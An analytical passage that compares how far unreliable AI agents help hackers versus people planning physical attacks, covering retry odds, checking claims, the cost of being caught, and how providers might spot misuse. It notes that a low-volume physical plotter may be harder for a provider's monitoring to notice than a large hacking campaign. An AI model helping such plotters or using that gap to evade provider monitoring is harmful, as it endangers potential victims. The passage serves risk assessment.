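Hackers can make use of an unreliable agent because they can try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hacker who attacks 30 organisations has a 79 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Someone planning a single bombing with the same chance of success has a 95 per cent chance of failing. Artificial Analysis points out that attempts that might not work can be useful in programming. They are much less useful when a failed attempt injures the plotter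 or brings the police.

A hacker can also quickly check whether an agent's claims are true, for example by trying a stolen password. Someone planning a physical attack may be unable to test a device or check a claim about a building without being noticed. A physical attack requires someone to take part in person, at least for now, while a hacker doesn't need an accomplice at the target.

Getting caught also has different consequences. A spy working from a country that protects him may lose his accounts and open new ones, while a plotter in a Western city usually goes to jail. The success of hackers who treat discovery as routine is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would help people whose plots end the first time they are discovered.

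An agent could more easily help with a physical plot's computer work. It could do research, translate messages, keep records and maintain false identities, as in a hacking campaign, and leave the same detailed records for investigators to find. But a physical plotter might be harder for a provider to notice. The 2025 spying campaign produced thousands of requests, while someone planning a knife attack might ask a few dozen questions over several months. The provider would have to recognise the danger from the content of those questions.
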